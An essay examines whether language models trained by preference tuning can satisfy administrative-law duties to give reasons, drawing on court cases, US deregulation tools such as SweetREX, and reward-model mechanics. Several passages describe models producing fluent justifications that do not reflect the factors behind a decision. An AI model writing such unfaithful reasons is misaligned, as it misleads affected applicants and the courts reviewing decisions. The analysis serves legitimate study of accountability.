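# Can preference-tuned AI models meet public bodies' duties to give reasons and allow challenge?

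## What public bodies owe the people they decide about, and what preference tuning is

The duty to give reasons is a public body's legal obligation to tell the person affected by a decision the grounds for it. Legislatures and courts in many countries impose some version of this duty on officials who decide about benefits, housing, licences, planning permission or prison terms. People who disagree with a decision can appeal, in which case a tribunal or a more senior official considers the case again. They can also seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the public body acted lawfully, not whether the court would have made the same decision.

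Officials have begun to do some of this work with language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. Developers train the widely used models further through preference tuning, which steers a model towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. Some people regard this training as oversight that makes the model's output accountable. The legal duties are much older than the models, and a refused benefit application shows how these duties work.

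### From a refusal letter to a court

Suppose a man with a damaged spine applies to a public agency for a disability benefit. Under the statute, he qualifies if he cannot walk more than 50 metres without severe pain. The agency refuses, telling him only that he does not meet the conditions. That gives him no specific finding to dispute. If the agency had written that an assessor saw him walk 200 metres on 3 March and recorded no sign of pain, he could reply that he had stopped four times, that he had taken strong painkillers that morning, or that the assessor had mixed up two files.

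His first step is usually to ask the agency to reconsider. If it stands by the refusal, he can appeal to a tribunal, which can decide the facts, hear from him, read a letter from his doctor and award the benefit itself. Judicial review comes last, or where the law provides no appeal, and it is narrower. The judge will not assess how far he can walk, only whether the agency read the statute correctly, took the relevant evidence into account and treated him fairly. In *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law* (2026), a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, a judge recalled that English public law is normally not concerned with the substance of a decision. The man may therefore lose in court even if he is right about his spine, and if he wins, the agency may still refuse him again with proper reasons.

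The US Supreme Court described a real route of this kind in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), although New York City officials in that case had stopped existing welfare payments, not refused new applications. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility discussed the doubts with the recipient and then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record. If that official also agreed, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a "fair hearing" before an independent state officer, with oral evidence and cross-examination, only after payments had stopped, and could seek judicial review after that. A recipient who won the hearing received all the money the city had wrongly withheld.

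The Court found nothing wrong with the letter but objected that the hearing came only after payments ended. People on welfare have nothing else to live on while they wait, so the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled them to appear in person before the money stopped. The official who decided then had to state the reasons and indicate the evidence, but did not have to write a full opinion. Justice Black dissented, partly because the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing until each had had a hearing. A footnote in the judgment notes that state rules promised the fair hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but that it emerged in oral argument that officials did not keep to either limit.

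### Why courts insist on reasons, and how much they insist on

Reasons let a citizen understand a decision in order to contest it, as Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) explain to programmers in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*. English judges have added that reasons also help courts review decisions. In the House of Lords case *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993), four men serving life sentences for murder could work out roughly what minimum term the Home Secretary had set for each of them, from 11 years to as many as 20, but could not find out why. "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that," Lord Mustill wrote. Without the reasoning, a prisoner had virtually no means of discovering whether the Home Secretary had made a mistake that a court could correct on judicial review. The Lords held that a prisoner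 was entitled to the substance of the judges' advice on his case and to the Home Secretary's reasons.

Giving reasons also affects the official who writes them. In *Regina v London Borough of Islington, ex parte Hinds*, a 1995 case about a homelessness application, the court called giving reasons a self-disciplining exercise. An official who has to explain why an applicant fails the 50-metre condition may notice while writing that the applicant meets it.

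When a public body must give reasons for its decisions depends on the country. Denmark and Germany have general statutes that require reasons for administrative decisions. English common law contains no general duty, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), but fairness can create one in particular circumstances, and many English statutes create one expressly. In the Dover case, the Court cancelled a planning permission because the council had breached a duty to give reasons. Councillors had approved a large housing scheme in a protected landscape and rejected the limits their own planning officers had recommended. Environmental regulations required them to publish their main reasons, but they never explained why they thought landscaping would screen the houses when their officers considered it largely ineffective. The council made no attempt to supply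 the missing reasons in the three years after it granted permission.

Where a duty to give reasons exists, the standard is often modest. The leading English statement is the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004). A planning inspector had allowed a seriously ill woman to stay on her own land in the Green Belt. The Court of Appeal had demanded a much fuller analysis from him, but the Lords disagreed. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate and must explain the conclusions on the main disputed issues, but they can be short, and a challenger has to show that the gap in them caused substantial prejudice. Lord Brown observed that not everyone would have agreed with the inspector, but "there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

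American courts apply a demanding version of the duty to give reasons to federal agencies. An agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made, and it may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. In the *State Farm* case of 1983, the US Supreme Court found that a road-safety agency had not adequately explained why it withdrew its requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars, and told it to reconsider or to keep or amend the rule. This standard may not last. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, thinks that a majority committed to the literal text of statutes could make a good case for overruling it, though he hopes it will not, and he notes that the Court relied on the same line of doctrine in 2024 and 2025. Under the older approach, which the Court took in 1935, an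 agency's action could be upheld merely because its lawyer could suggest a plausible justification, even one composed after the decision.

Canadian judges focus on the written reasons when they review an official decision. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), according to Daly's *One Year of Vavilov*, officials show that a decision is reasonable mainly through their reasons, and a reviewing court starts from those reasons instead of asking what it would have decided. The challenger carries the burden of proof. Officials must also show through their reasons that they listened to the parties, which Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* calls "responsive justification".

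Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. *Case 2*, a chapter by Zußner, Wang and colleagues from other countries (2026), applies several legal systems to one invented dispute. An authority refuses a kiosk licence after a negative opinion from an AI program and adds only that the licence would be contrary to the public interest. Leonardo Parona, who wrote the part on EU law, concludes that such a refusal would breach Article 41. He also expects the EU's court to reject reasons that the authority supplies after the case has begun, because the applicant needs them earlier to judge whether the decision is worth challenging.

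Under these standards, the man with the damaged spine can expect an official to give the main grounds for the decision and connect the statute to his own facts, but not to record every thought. Under most of the modern standards, he can also expect those to be the grounds on which the agency acted at the time.

### How preference tuning works

A developer first trains a language model on a very large collection of documents, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. This training alone does not make the model helpful, polite or safe, so the developer then uses preference tuning. The developer has raters choose the better of two answers to the same request, and repeats this for many pairs. The raters may be people following written instructions or another AI model applying a set of principles. The developer usually uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model,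 to score new answers roughly as the raters would have, and then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Some developers also publish the principles they want their models to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Such a document can guide raters or be used directly in training. It is written in ordinary language and covers matters such as honesty and harm in much more general terms than a 50-metre walking condition. After tuning, the effect of all those comparisons is spread across the model's numerical settings, which contain no written rule such as "refuse if the applicant walked 200 metres".

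An explicit rule system has such a line, because it decides by written conditions that people can read, trace and test one by one. If the agency's programmer left out the words "without severe pain", a lawyer can find the omission and a court can hold the rule unlawful. Until somebody finds it, though, the system will refuse every applicant who can walk 51 metres only in severe pain. Guintchev and colleagues add that people without the training cannot read laws written in formal languages, and that a program may give a result without explicitly stating the grounds. These problems make explicit rules a useful comparison, because the rules can be bad and an official can use them to avoid responsibility.

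### The claim that oversight is already inside the model

The case for treating a preference-tuned model as accountable is stronger than it may first appear. An agency supervises a caseworker without inspecting her thoughts. It selects and trains her, gives her guidance, corrects some of her work and trusts her with most of her files. Preference tuning does something similar on a larger scale. Raters have compared great numbers of answers and marked down the dishonest, careless and unfair ones. The developer's principles are public, so critics can challenge them before the model decides anything. The model also doesn't get tired or take a personal dislike to an applicant. Each output therefore already reflects human judgement, and a tribunal hearing an appeal is rechecking something that people have in effect checked before. On this view, demanding the true inner cause of every refusal holds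 the model to a standard that no human official has ever met.

Careful training does prevent errors, and an error that never happens needs no appeal. But an agency could not answer the man's complaint by saying that its caseworker had done well in training. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone gives an account to a forum, such as a court or an auditor, that can discuss the account and impose consequences. The raters are not such a forum for this refusal, because they finished their work before he applied, they never saw his file, and he cannot write to them.

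A defender of the claim can accept all that and still argue that the raters need not be a forum, as long as their judgement carries over to new cases so reliably that the forum has very little left to correct. The dispute then depends on evidence, which can be split into four tests: whether the stated reasons are the real ones, whether they are specific enough to contest, whether someone with legal authority set the standard, and whether a successful challenge changes the outcome.

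Stated reasons are the explanation given with a decision, and they are faithful to the degree that they report the factors that produced it. Suppose the letter cites the 200 metres, but the model would have refused the man anyway because his form was short and badly spelled. He can disprove the 200 metres without changing the decision, since the distance never mattered, and the error that a court would have corrected stays hidden. Lord Mustill had the same worry about the prisoners, but they knew they had no explanation. Human officials give unfaithful reasons too, since one who distrusts an applicant can easily write that the medical evidence was thin.

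A faithful reason can still be too vague to be useful. "Contrary to the public interest" may be an honest account of what an authority thought, but the kiosk owner can do nothing with it. Specific reasons support contestability, which is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. They also help the applicant find recourse, a change the applicant can make that would alter the decision, such as supplying a missing specialist report.

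Legal authority is a separate matter. In *Doody* the Lords stressed that Parliament had entrusted the decision to the Home Secretary, not the judges, and in *State Farm* the Supreme Court limited the agency to the factors Congress intended it to consider. If "severe pain" comes to mean what a developer's raters found convincing, then people no legislature appointed have decided part of the test for a public benefit. Even if they decided it sensibly, the man would still be entitled to ask who gave them the power to do so.

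Legal systems differ considerably in what a successful challenge achieves. The New York recipients got their money back, and the Dover objectors had the planning permission quashed. In the kiosk study, Matthias Zußner explains that an Austrian administrative court must decide the licence case itself. The American road-safety agency, by contrast, only had to reconsider its decision. Software adds a further complication because the agency will use the same system on the next file. The agency can rewrite a faulty rule, but it is much less obvious what it would have to change in a tuned model so that the next man with a bad back is not refused for the same reason.

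### Deciding, recommending, drafting

How the tests apply to a model depends on the job officials give it. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish automated processes that produce a decision from those that produce information a person uses to decide. Language models have made a third job common, which is writing up the reasons for a decision a person has already taken.

When a model makes the decision, no official has reasons to report, so the value of the explanation depends on whether the model's stated reasons are faithful. When the model recommends a decision, the official may have weighed the file herself or may simply have agreed. If councillors follow their planning officer's report, English courts normally infer that they adopted the officer's reasons. An agency might want courts to infer the same about an official who follows a model, but that would be reasonable only if the model's text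 recorded what actually led to the recommendation. When the model only drafts the decision letter, the real reasons are the official's, and the risk is that the letter gives better reasons than the ones she acted on.

These jobs are harder to separate in practice than in theory. An official with forty files open may ask the model for a draft refusal before she has made up her mind, find it persuasive and sign it. The agency's records will show that she made the decision and that the model helped with the wording.

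## Legal argument: does it matter what wrote the reasons?

If an official signs a refusal that a model drafted, the applicant gets a letter that looks just like one the official wrote. Lawyers disagree about whether it matters that a model wrote the reasons. Some think a court should judge only whether the text is coherent, deals with the main points and fits the evidence. Others think reasons count only if the official with authority to decide arrived at them by considering the case.

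American lawyers have debated this question mostly about regulations, the general rules that federal agencies make under powers from Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, explain the final rule, and respond to significant comments. Repealing a rule usually takes the same steps. The explanations are long and laborious to write, so drafting them is an obvious use for a language model.

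### Plans to write and repeal rules with models

In July 2025 the Washington Post obtained a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting unit in the Trump administration. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, DOGE said in it that an AI tool had found that 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations "can be deleted". According to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, DOGE planned 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

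DOGE pitched its tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that summer under the name SweetREX. Its instructions and slides became public through freedom of information requests, as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). DOGE estimated that lawyers spent 30 hours on each section of a regulation without the tool and would spend 1.2 hours with it. It also estimated that the tool would cut the time they needed to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments from ten hours to 12 minutes. Even ten hours would allow only about a third of a second per comment. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect" and said the work often took weeks even on rules the department wanted out quickly.

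According to the slides, agency staff "make all the decisions", but the instructions describe elimination as "the default case". Employees had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section for which the tool had found no statutory basis, but only one to justify deleting a section the tool would have kept. The tool's criteria also went beyond what statutes require. One was whether a regulation's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits, a policy judgement that Congress permits under some statutes but not others.

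ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation also planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. At a demonstration for staff in December, the presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee recalled that Gemini's sample looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the legal text that would go into the regulations.

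Little of this had appeared in published rules by late 2026. DOGE had disbanded, and Ascher and Lewis noted that the large number of repeals it had predicted for autumn 2025 never reached the White House office that reviews rules. That office announced a much smaller programme, of 702 rules by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review*. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes heavier use, saying that SweetREX reviewed more than a thousand HUD sections and reportedly wrote all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But a person familiar with the HUD documents told FedScoop in May that neither those documents nor the government's official register showed whether HUD had written or repealed any rule with the tool. HUD's AI inventory did not list SweetREX.

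Agencies have moved ahead with narrower uses. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using generative AI to judge whether commenters supported or opposed a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation was using AI to categorise comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes a tool, reported by the Treasury, that identifies rules to rescind and drafts the documents.

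### Judging the text

These plans led *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, to hold a symposium on AI and the APA. Jones and Ünel made the clearest case for judging a rule by its text in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* They expect courts to review a rule on its face. If the agency has supported the rule with evidence, answered significant comments and explained itself coherently, a court is unlikely to ask how it used AI, except perhaps when something outside the rule suggests that it relied on AI too heavily. If the agency ignored key evidence, a court will set the rule aside whether or not a model helped write it.

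Jones and Ünel are partly predicting what judges will do, and they advise agencies to disclose their use of AI and keep people in charge. But they also point out that rulemaking is already far from careful deliberation. Agencies often settle a rule almost completely before the public comments on it, then write their answers with future lawsuits in mind. They also hire contractors to read and summarise the comments. A court that accepts these practices would need to explain why software is different.

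A similar argument in Europe distinguishes two meanings of "explanation". A causal explanation describes the process that produced a decision, while a legal explanation connects the decision to the law and the facts. Suppose a Danish municipality refuses to compensate a parent who has given up work to care for a sick child. The parent needs to know why the child's illness does not count as serious under the statute. No one would ask for an account of the caseworker's brain activity, and on this view an account of a model's calculations would be just as useless. Supporters conclude that the same standard should bind humans and machines. They have proposed a blind trial in which a caseworker and a machine each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official picks the more convincing draft without knowing who or what wrote it. The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a similar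 test for courts, accepting AI-written opinions if they are indistinguishable from those of expert human judges.

This approach helps the man with the damaged spine because it concentrates on something he can use. He can dispute the finding that he walked 200 metres whether a person or a model wrote it, and a tribunal hearing his appeal can decide the question afresh.

Judicial review gives less protection to a person challenging a decision, because the judge relies on the reasons to find mistakes. In the Dover planning case, a model could have written the missing paragraph about landscaping in seconds, even if no councillor had considered the subject. The planning permission might then have survived, and nobody outside the council would have known that the paragraph didn't reflect anyone's thinking.

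Applying the human standard to machines also brings in a requirement that its supporters may not want. Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful about the grounds for the decision. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is truthful, and the blind trial does not test for it. In the trial, a senior official chooses the draft that seems best, and a false account of why someone lost a benefit can be better written than a true one. Preference tuning makes this problem worse because it rewards what raters like.

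### When American courts look behind the text

Three American decisions come up repeatedly in this debate. The oldest is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Supreme Court found that the earlier rulings on managers' duties that the Commission had relied on did not support its order, and refused to consider other grounds offered by the Commission's lawyers. A court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and those grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained". The Commission later reached the same result for new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

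People who want to judge the published text can cite *Chenery* because it ties the agency to that text, and people who want real deliberation can cite it because it concerns the grounds on which the agency acted. Before language models, the text usually reflected those grounds, because writing a full justification took so long that agencies did much of it while deciding. Now an agency can decide first, then generate a hundred pages of justification and publish both the same day. If its lawyers add nothing later, it complies with *Chenery* on paper, even though the justification came after the decision, as a lawyer's argument in court would.

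*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows that a court will sometimes reject reasons that look adequate. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court accepted that the law allowed him to add the question and that the evidence supported doing so. But the record showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had prompted the Justice Department to request it. The Court concluded that the explanation was contrived and sent the decision back.

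According to Ascher and Lewis, an agency that rubber-stamps a course of action chosen by a model risks the same finding. The comparison is imperfect because Ross had apparently decided for one reason and announced another, whereas an official who signs a model's draft without thinking may have no secret reason. The case also depended on unusually revealing documents. Courts normally presume that officials acted properly and look only at the agency's official record. *Notice & Comment*'s closing essay, *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, leaves open how far judges could get past these rules to examine an agency's use of AI.

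If an agency keeps its prompts, though, a court could have better evidence than it usually gets about human officials. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida imagines an agency that tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". That instruction would give a judge strong evidence that the agency was not open to persuasion. HUD employees' instructions to treat elimination as the default could be similar evidence in a lawsuit, if anyone could connect them to a particular repeal.

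In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a computer model to forecast the effects of limits on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the agency's rule but insisted that responsibility for the policy decision "remains with the agency rather than the computer". In the same line of cases, courts have required agencies to explain the assumptions behind their models and defend them when challenged. Ascher and Lewis would extend this requirement to language models, so that an agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable.

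The extension is reasonable, but it would give challengers less to test. An economist who doubts an assumption about coal prices can change the number and rerun the forecast, but a tuned language model has no comparable list of assumptions. A challenger who demanded disclosure under a 1970s precedent could also lead the court to overturn it. Adam Crews, another symposium contributor, warns that today's judges pay closer attention to the literal text of statutes and may simply ask where the APA requires an agency to disclose its use of AI.

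### Reasons as the result of deliberation

Those who insist on deliberation can cite the APA, which lets an agency adopt a rule only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented". The appeals court in Washington has warned that an agency may breach this duty by relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of the comments. Ascher and Lewis think relying on a model's summaries may also breach it if nobody makes an independent effort to review the comments, and they doubt that a hundredth of a second per comment would be enough review. They are less confident about a separate rule that disqualifies an official whose mind is unalterably closed. They know of no case in which a challenger has met that standard, though they think a model's prompts could make it easier to meet.

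Aida explains that this was less of a worry when only people could write the answers to comments, because a detailed answer was fair evidence that someone had read the comment and thought about it. The APA treats writing as evidence of thought, but that evidence becomes unreliable when writing takes little effort. She imagines HUD using a model to draft the proposal, analyse the comments and write the final explanation, with one person reviewing each document. The public might get fuller answers than ever before, but possibly no one at HUD would have read even the best comments in full.

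Aida acknowledges that people who defend their own proposals can be stubborn too. But she argues that a junior employee who has to write a rebuttal may begin to doubt it, while a model told to reject every criticism will probably comply. Her argument is plausible, and the English judges who called giving reasons a self-disciplining exercise had the same effect in mind. But it relies on a common experience of writing rather than measurements of how often officials change their decisions while drafting. If that happens in one case in a thousand, the loss from having a model write the reasons is small for most applicants, but not for the one who would otherwise have received an award.

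*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) makes the argument closest to the man's claim. It imagines a disability agency that scores applications by the words in them. An applicant might lose 50 points because the records show he can walk, but only 25 if they add that he needs a walker and manages just 300 feet. With enough of these adjustments, nobody could explain a score in ordinary language, and the agency might ask a language model to write an opinion justifying the result. Pasquale and Malgieri would not allow this. Even if the opinion contained no errors, it would have been written to fit an existing score, so the applicant would be challenging reasons that did not produce the score.

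They would, however, let an agency use such scores to approve a small number of urgent claims quickly and without written reasons, though never to refuse a claim that had passed a low threshold of plausibility. This is a sensible limit, because someone who has received the benefit has little need to contest the decision.

Dooling, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, goes further than the others. She thinks an official with a duty to give reasons must not delegate writing them at all. Editing someone else's draft is not enough, in her view, because a busy person too easily accepts the way it frames the question. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't justify their first view of the case when they try to write it down. An official who starts from a finished draft may never discover such a problem.

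The obvious objection is that senior officials have always signed documents they did not write. Dooling does not expect cabinet secretaries to draft regulations. She regards a rule as the work of the whole agency, and she counts AI systems, like contractors and lobbyists, as outside the agency. That distinction makes sense for lobbyists, who have their own interests. It is harder to apply to a model that an agency runs on its own files under its own instructions, although a private developer's raters will have shaped how that model writes.

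Ascher, writing alone, compares models to junior employees, whose work is useful but needs serious review. He says an agency should not generate more text than its staff can properly check, or use a model where checking the answer would take as much effort as working it out. For example, a lawyer can verify a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court case, but verifying that it is consistent with every relevant case would mean doing the research again. By this measure, DOGE's 12 minutes would be far too short.

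Orbea and Froude argue in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that courts should scrutinise regulations more closely when Congress has left an agency broad value judgements, when AI did substantive drafting or analysis, and when people's rights or safety are at stake. These factors also fit a benefit refusal quite well. The 50-metre distance leaves little room for judgement, "severe pain" leaves more, and the man's income depends on both.

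If the law required deliberation, a court could strike down a correct and well-explained decision merely because an official had spent too little time on it. Having a human write the letter also does not guarantee that it is truthful. An applicant who receives a polished refusal normally cannot find out how much thought went into it.

### When the official adopts the draft

One view in European administrative law accepts reasons written by a model, but only on certain conditions. If the agency issues the model's decision without meaningful human involvement, the reasons do not satisfy the duty, because they do not show which factors mattered or how much, even if they look like legal reasoning. For example, a model trained on past building permits might recommend refusal because of the applicant's street or surname, then justify the refusal convincingly by the distance to the neighbour's wall.

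An official who uses the draft only as a starting point for her own decision can adopt its reasoning, even without changing a word, provided she checks it thoroughly against the file and the law and is free to reject it. The refusal then rests on her judgement, and the model only helped her reach it faster. If she has measured the distance to the wall herself and found it too short, the applicant loses nothing by not knowing how the model works.

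Agencies would have to make such checking likely, not just possible. They should test a system with the kind of officials who will use it before deploying it, and train those officials in its particular weaknesses. One suggestion is to plant occasional errors in the drafts and tell officials to expect them, to keep them reading critically. Supporters of this answer admit that people are tempted to sign a fluent draft, and that in practice it will be hard to tell whether an official has adopted the reasons or only approved them.

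Suppose the man's file contains a physiotherapist's note that he stopped four times during the 200-metre walk, but the model's draft omits it. The official reads the draft, sincerely believes it justifies the refusal, and signs. Everything in the letter is accurate. Someone who judges only the text would say that these are now her reasons, and that a court can compare them with the evidence if the man points to the note. But he may not know that the note exists, and nothing in the letter would lead him to look for it. Dooling would find a breach as soon as the official let the model write the reasons. Under the European conditions, the answer depends on whether she opened the file. A court could learn that only from her testimony or from records of the draft, the prompt and what she did before she signed.

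## Technical analysis: what preference tuning records and what it discards

A judge who obtains the draft, the prompt and the official's log may still want to know why the model left out the physiotherapist's note. The agency probably cannot explain the omission, because the model's habits come largely from its developer's training. Developers keep data from that training, and people who regard preference tuning as oversight could offer it as evidence. The data's value depends on what a rater's choice records and how the developer uses that choice.

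### From a choice to a score

In a hypothetical example, a developer shows 100 raters two draft letters, A and B, that explain the same benefit decision, and 70 choose A. For each rater, the developer stores the request, the two letters and the choice.

The developer then trains a reward model to give each letter a score, r. The usual method relies on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

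P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a rater chooses A. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. With 70 choices for A and 30 for B, the best fit is a predicted probability of 70%, which requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gap matters, so scores of 10.85 and 10 fit the data as well as 0.85 and 0.

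The 70 raters may all have chosen A because it gave the correct walking distance, or all because it sounded kinder. The stored data and the gap of 0.85 would be the same either way.

Developers train on many thousands of pairs. In some of them the accurate letter will be the curt one, and the reward model can learn from those pairs whether raters usually prefer accuracy or tone. This only works if the raters can recognise accuracy. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that raters without expertise judge quality by fluency, confidence and length, which rewards a legal answer for sounding right. A rater who has never read the disability statute cannot mark down a letter for ignoring the words "without severe pain".

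In the last stage, the developer adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × drift from the starting model

Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty keeps the model close to the fluent text it could already produce, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, derives the ideal solution to this kind of problem: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/λ).

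If A and B were the only options and the starting model was equally likely to write either, a λ of 1 would make it write A 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. A λ of 0.2 would make it write A almost 99% of the time. The developer can turn a split among the raters into near-certainty by changing λ alone, and an applicant who reads the confidently worded letter would never learn that 30 raters in 100 had preferred B.

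### What a court would find in the files

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that a comparison also does not show how strongly a rater preferred an answer, or whether the rater had personal taste or the public good in mind. They analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Two raters who choose the same answer as more truthful may be applying incompatible standards. Sorting the survey answers also required judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

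The instructions to raters might help a court, but they can give little guidance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it largely let its crowdworkers use "their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. The paper also notes that OpenAI once selected raters partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. A company designing a product can properly do both, but this gives the raters no legal authority to decide what "severe pain" means.

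Raters' votes produce no text for officials to apply and courts to read. Legislators also vote without recording their reasons, and statutes are not generally considered unaccountable on that ground, but legislators vote on such a text.

Developers could collect more information from raters. The raters for PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of comparisons, judged helpfulness and safety separately and checked answers against 19 categories of harm. A developer could also ask every rater to write a sentence of explanation. A court could learn from these explanations why people liked certain old answers, but not why the model omitted a note from this man's file, because no record connects a particular comparison to a particular sentence in a later letter.

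### Training on written principles

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's original method for training on written principles, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and revises it. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same kind of principle, and these comparisons replace human ones in the scoring stage. A developer could log the principle used for each comparison, which would be a better record than a rater's click alone. But Anthropic explained that the model draws one principle at a time, not the whole list, so the procedure has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

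Developers now publish much longer texts. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) contrast the two best known. Anthropic's constitution describes an ideal character, a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", while OpenAI's Model Spec gives more explicit directions about behaviour and whose instructions take priority. Frazier and Reddie add that no law obliges developers to disclose the main choices that shape a model's character.

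*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

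According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A public agency that builds a drafting tool would count as a developer and its caseworker as a user, but the man with the damaged spine is neither. The value of care does include attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's work, but a benefits tribunal enforces the statute and cannot enforce OpenAI's values.

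The Spec works well as a document to read and criticise, because it allows precise criticism that nobody could make of a million unexplained choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found it similar in substance. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for hard cases.

It works much less well as a rule. No one can work out step by step from harm minimisation and care whether the model will mention the physiotherapist's note, whereas anyone can apply the 50-metre condition to the facts in a file and get the result. A model can also depart from the Spec even when the text has not changed. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

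Published principles still influence what a model does. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), researchers working with Anthropic trained models on documents discussing a specification, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their specifications differed. Criticising a developer's principles is therefore worthwhile, because better principles can produce a better model. The result also shows that examples alone leave much about a model's values undetermined.

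Some systems can look up their specification and reason about it before they answer. This comes closest to an official applying written guidance, but a court could rely on the written reasoning only if it accurately described how the system reached its answer.

### How often raters depart from principles

Buyl and colleagues tried to identify the principles behind raters' choices. They compare raters to judges, who also have discretion when principles conflict or give no answer, but are constrained by precedent and appeals. They used the test portions of two public datasets, with 2,354 pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of an Anthropic dataset and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset included a complete list of principles, so they borrowed 21 statements from an earlier project on gathering principles from the public. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge, for each principle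 and each pair, which answer followed the principle better or whether neither clearly did.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, with at least one principle favouring each answer. In the other pairs, either every relevant principle favoured the same answer, which the researchers call consensus, or no principle favoured either answer. Some conflict was unavoidable because the list contains one principle that puts the common good above individual rights and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

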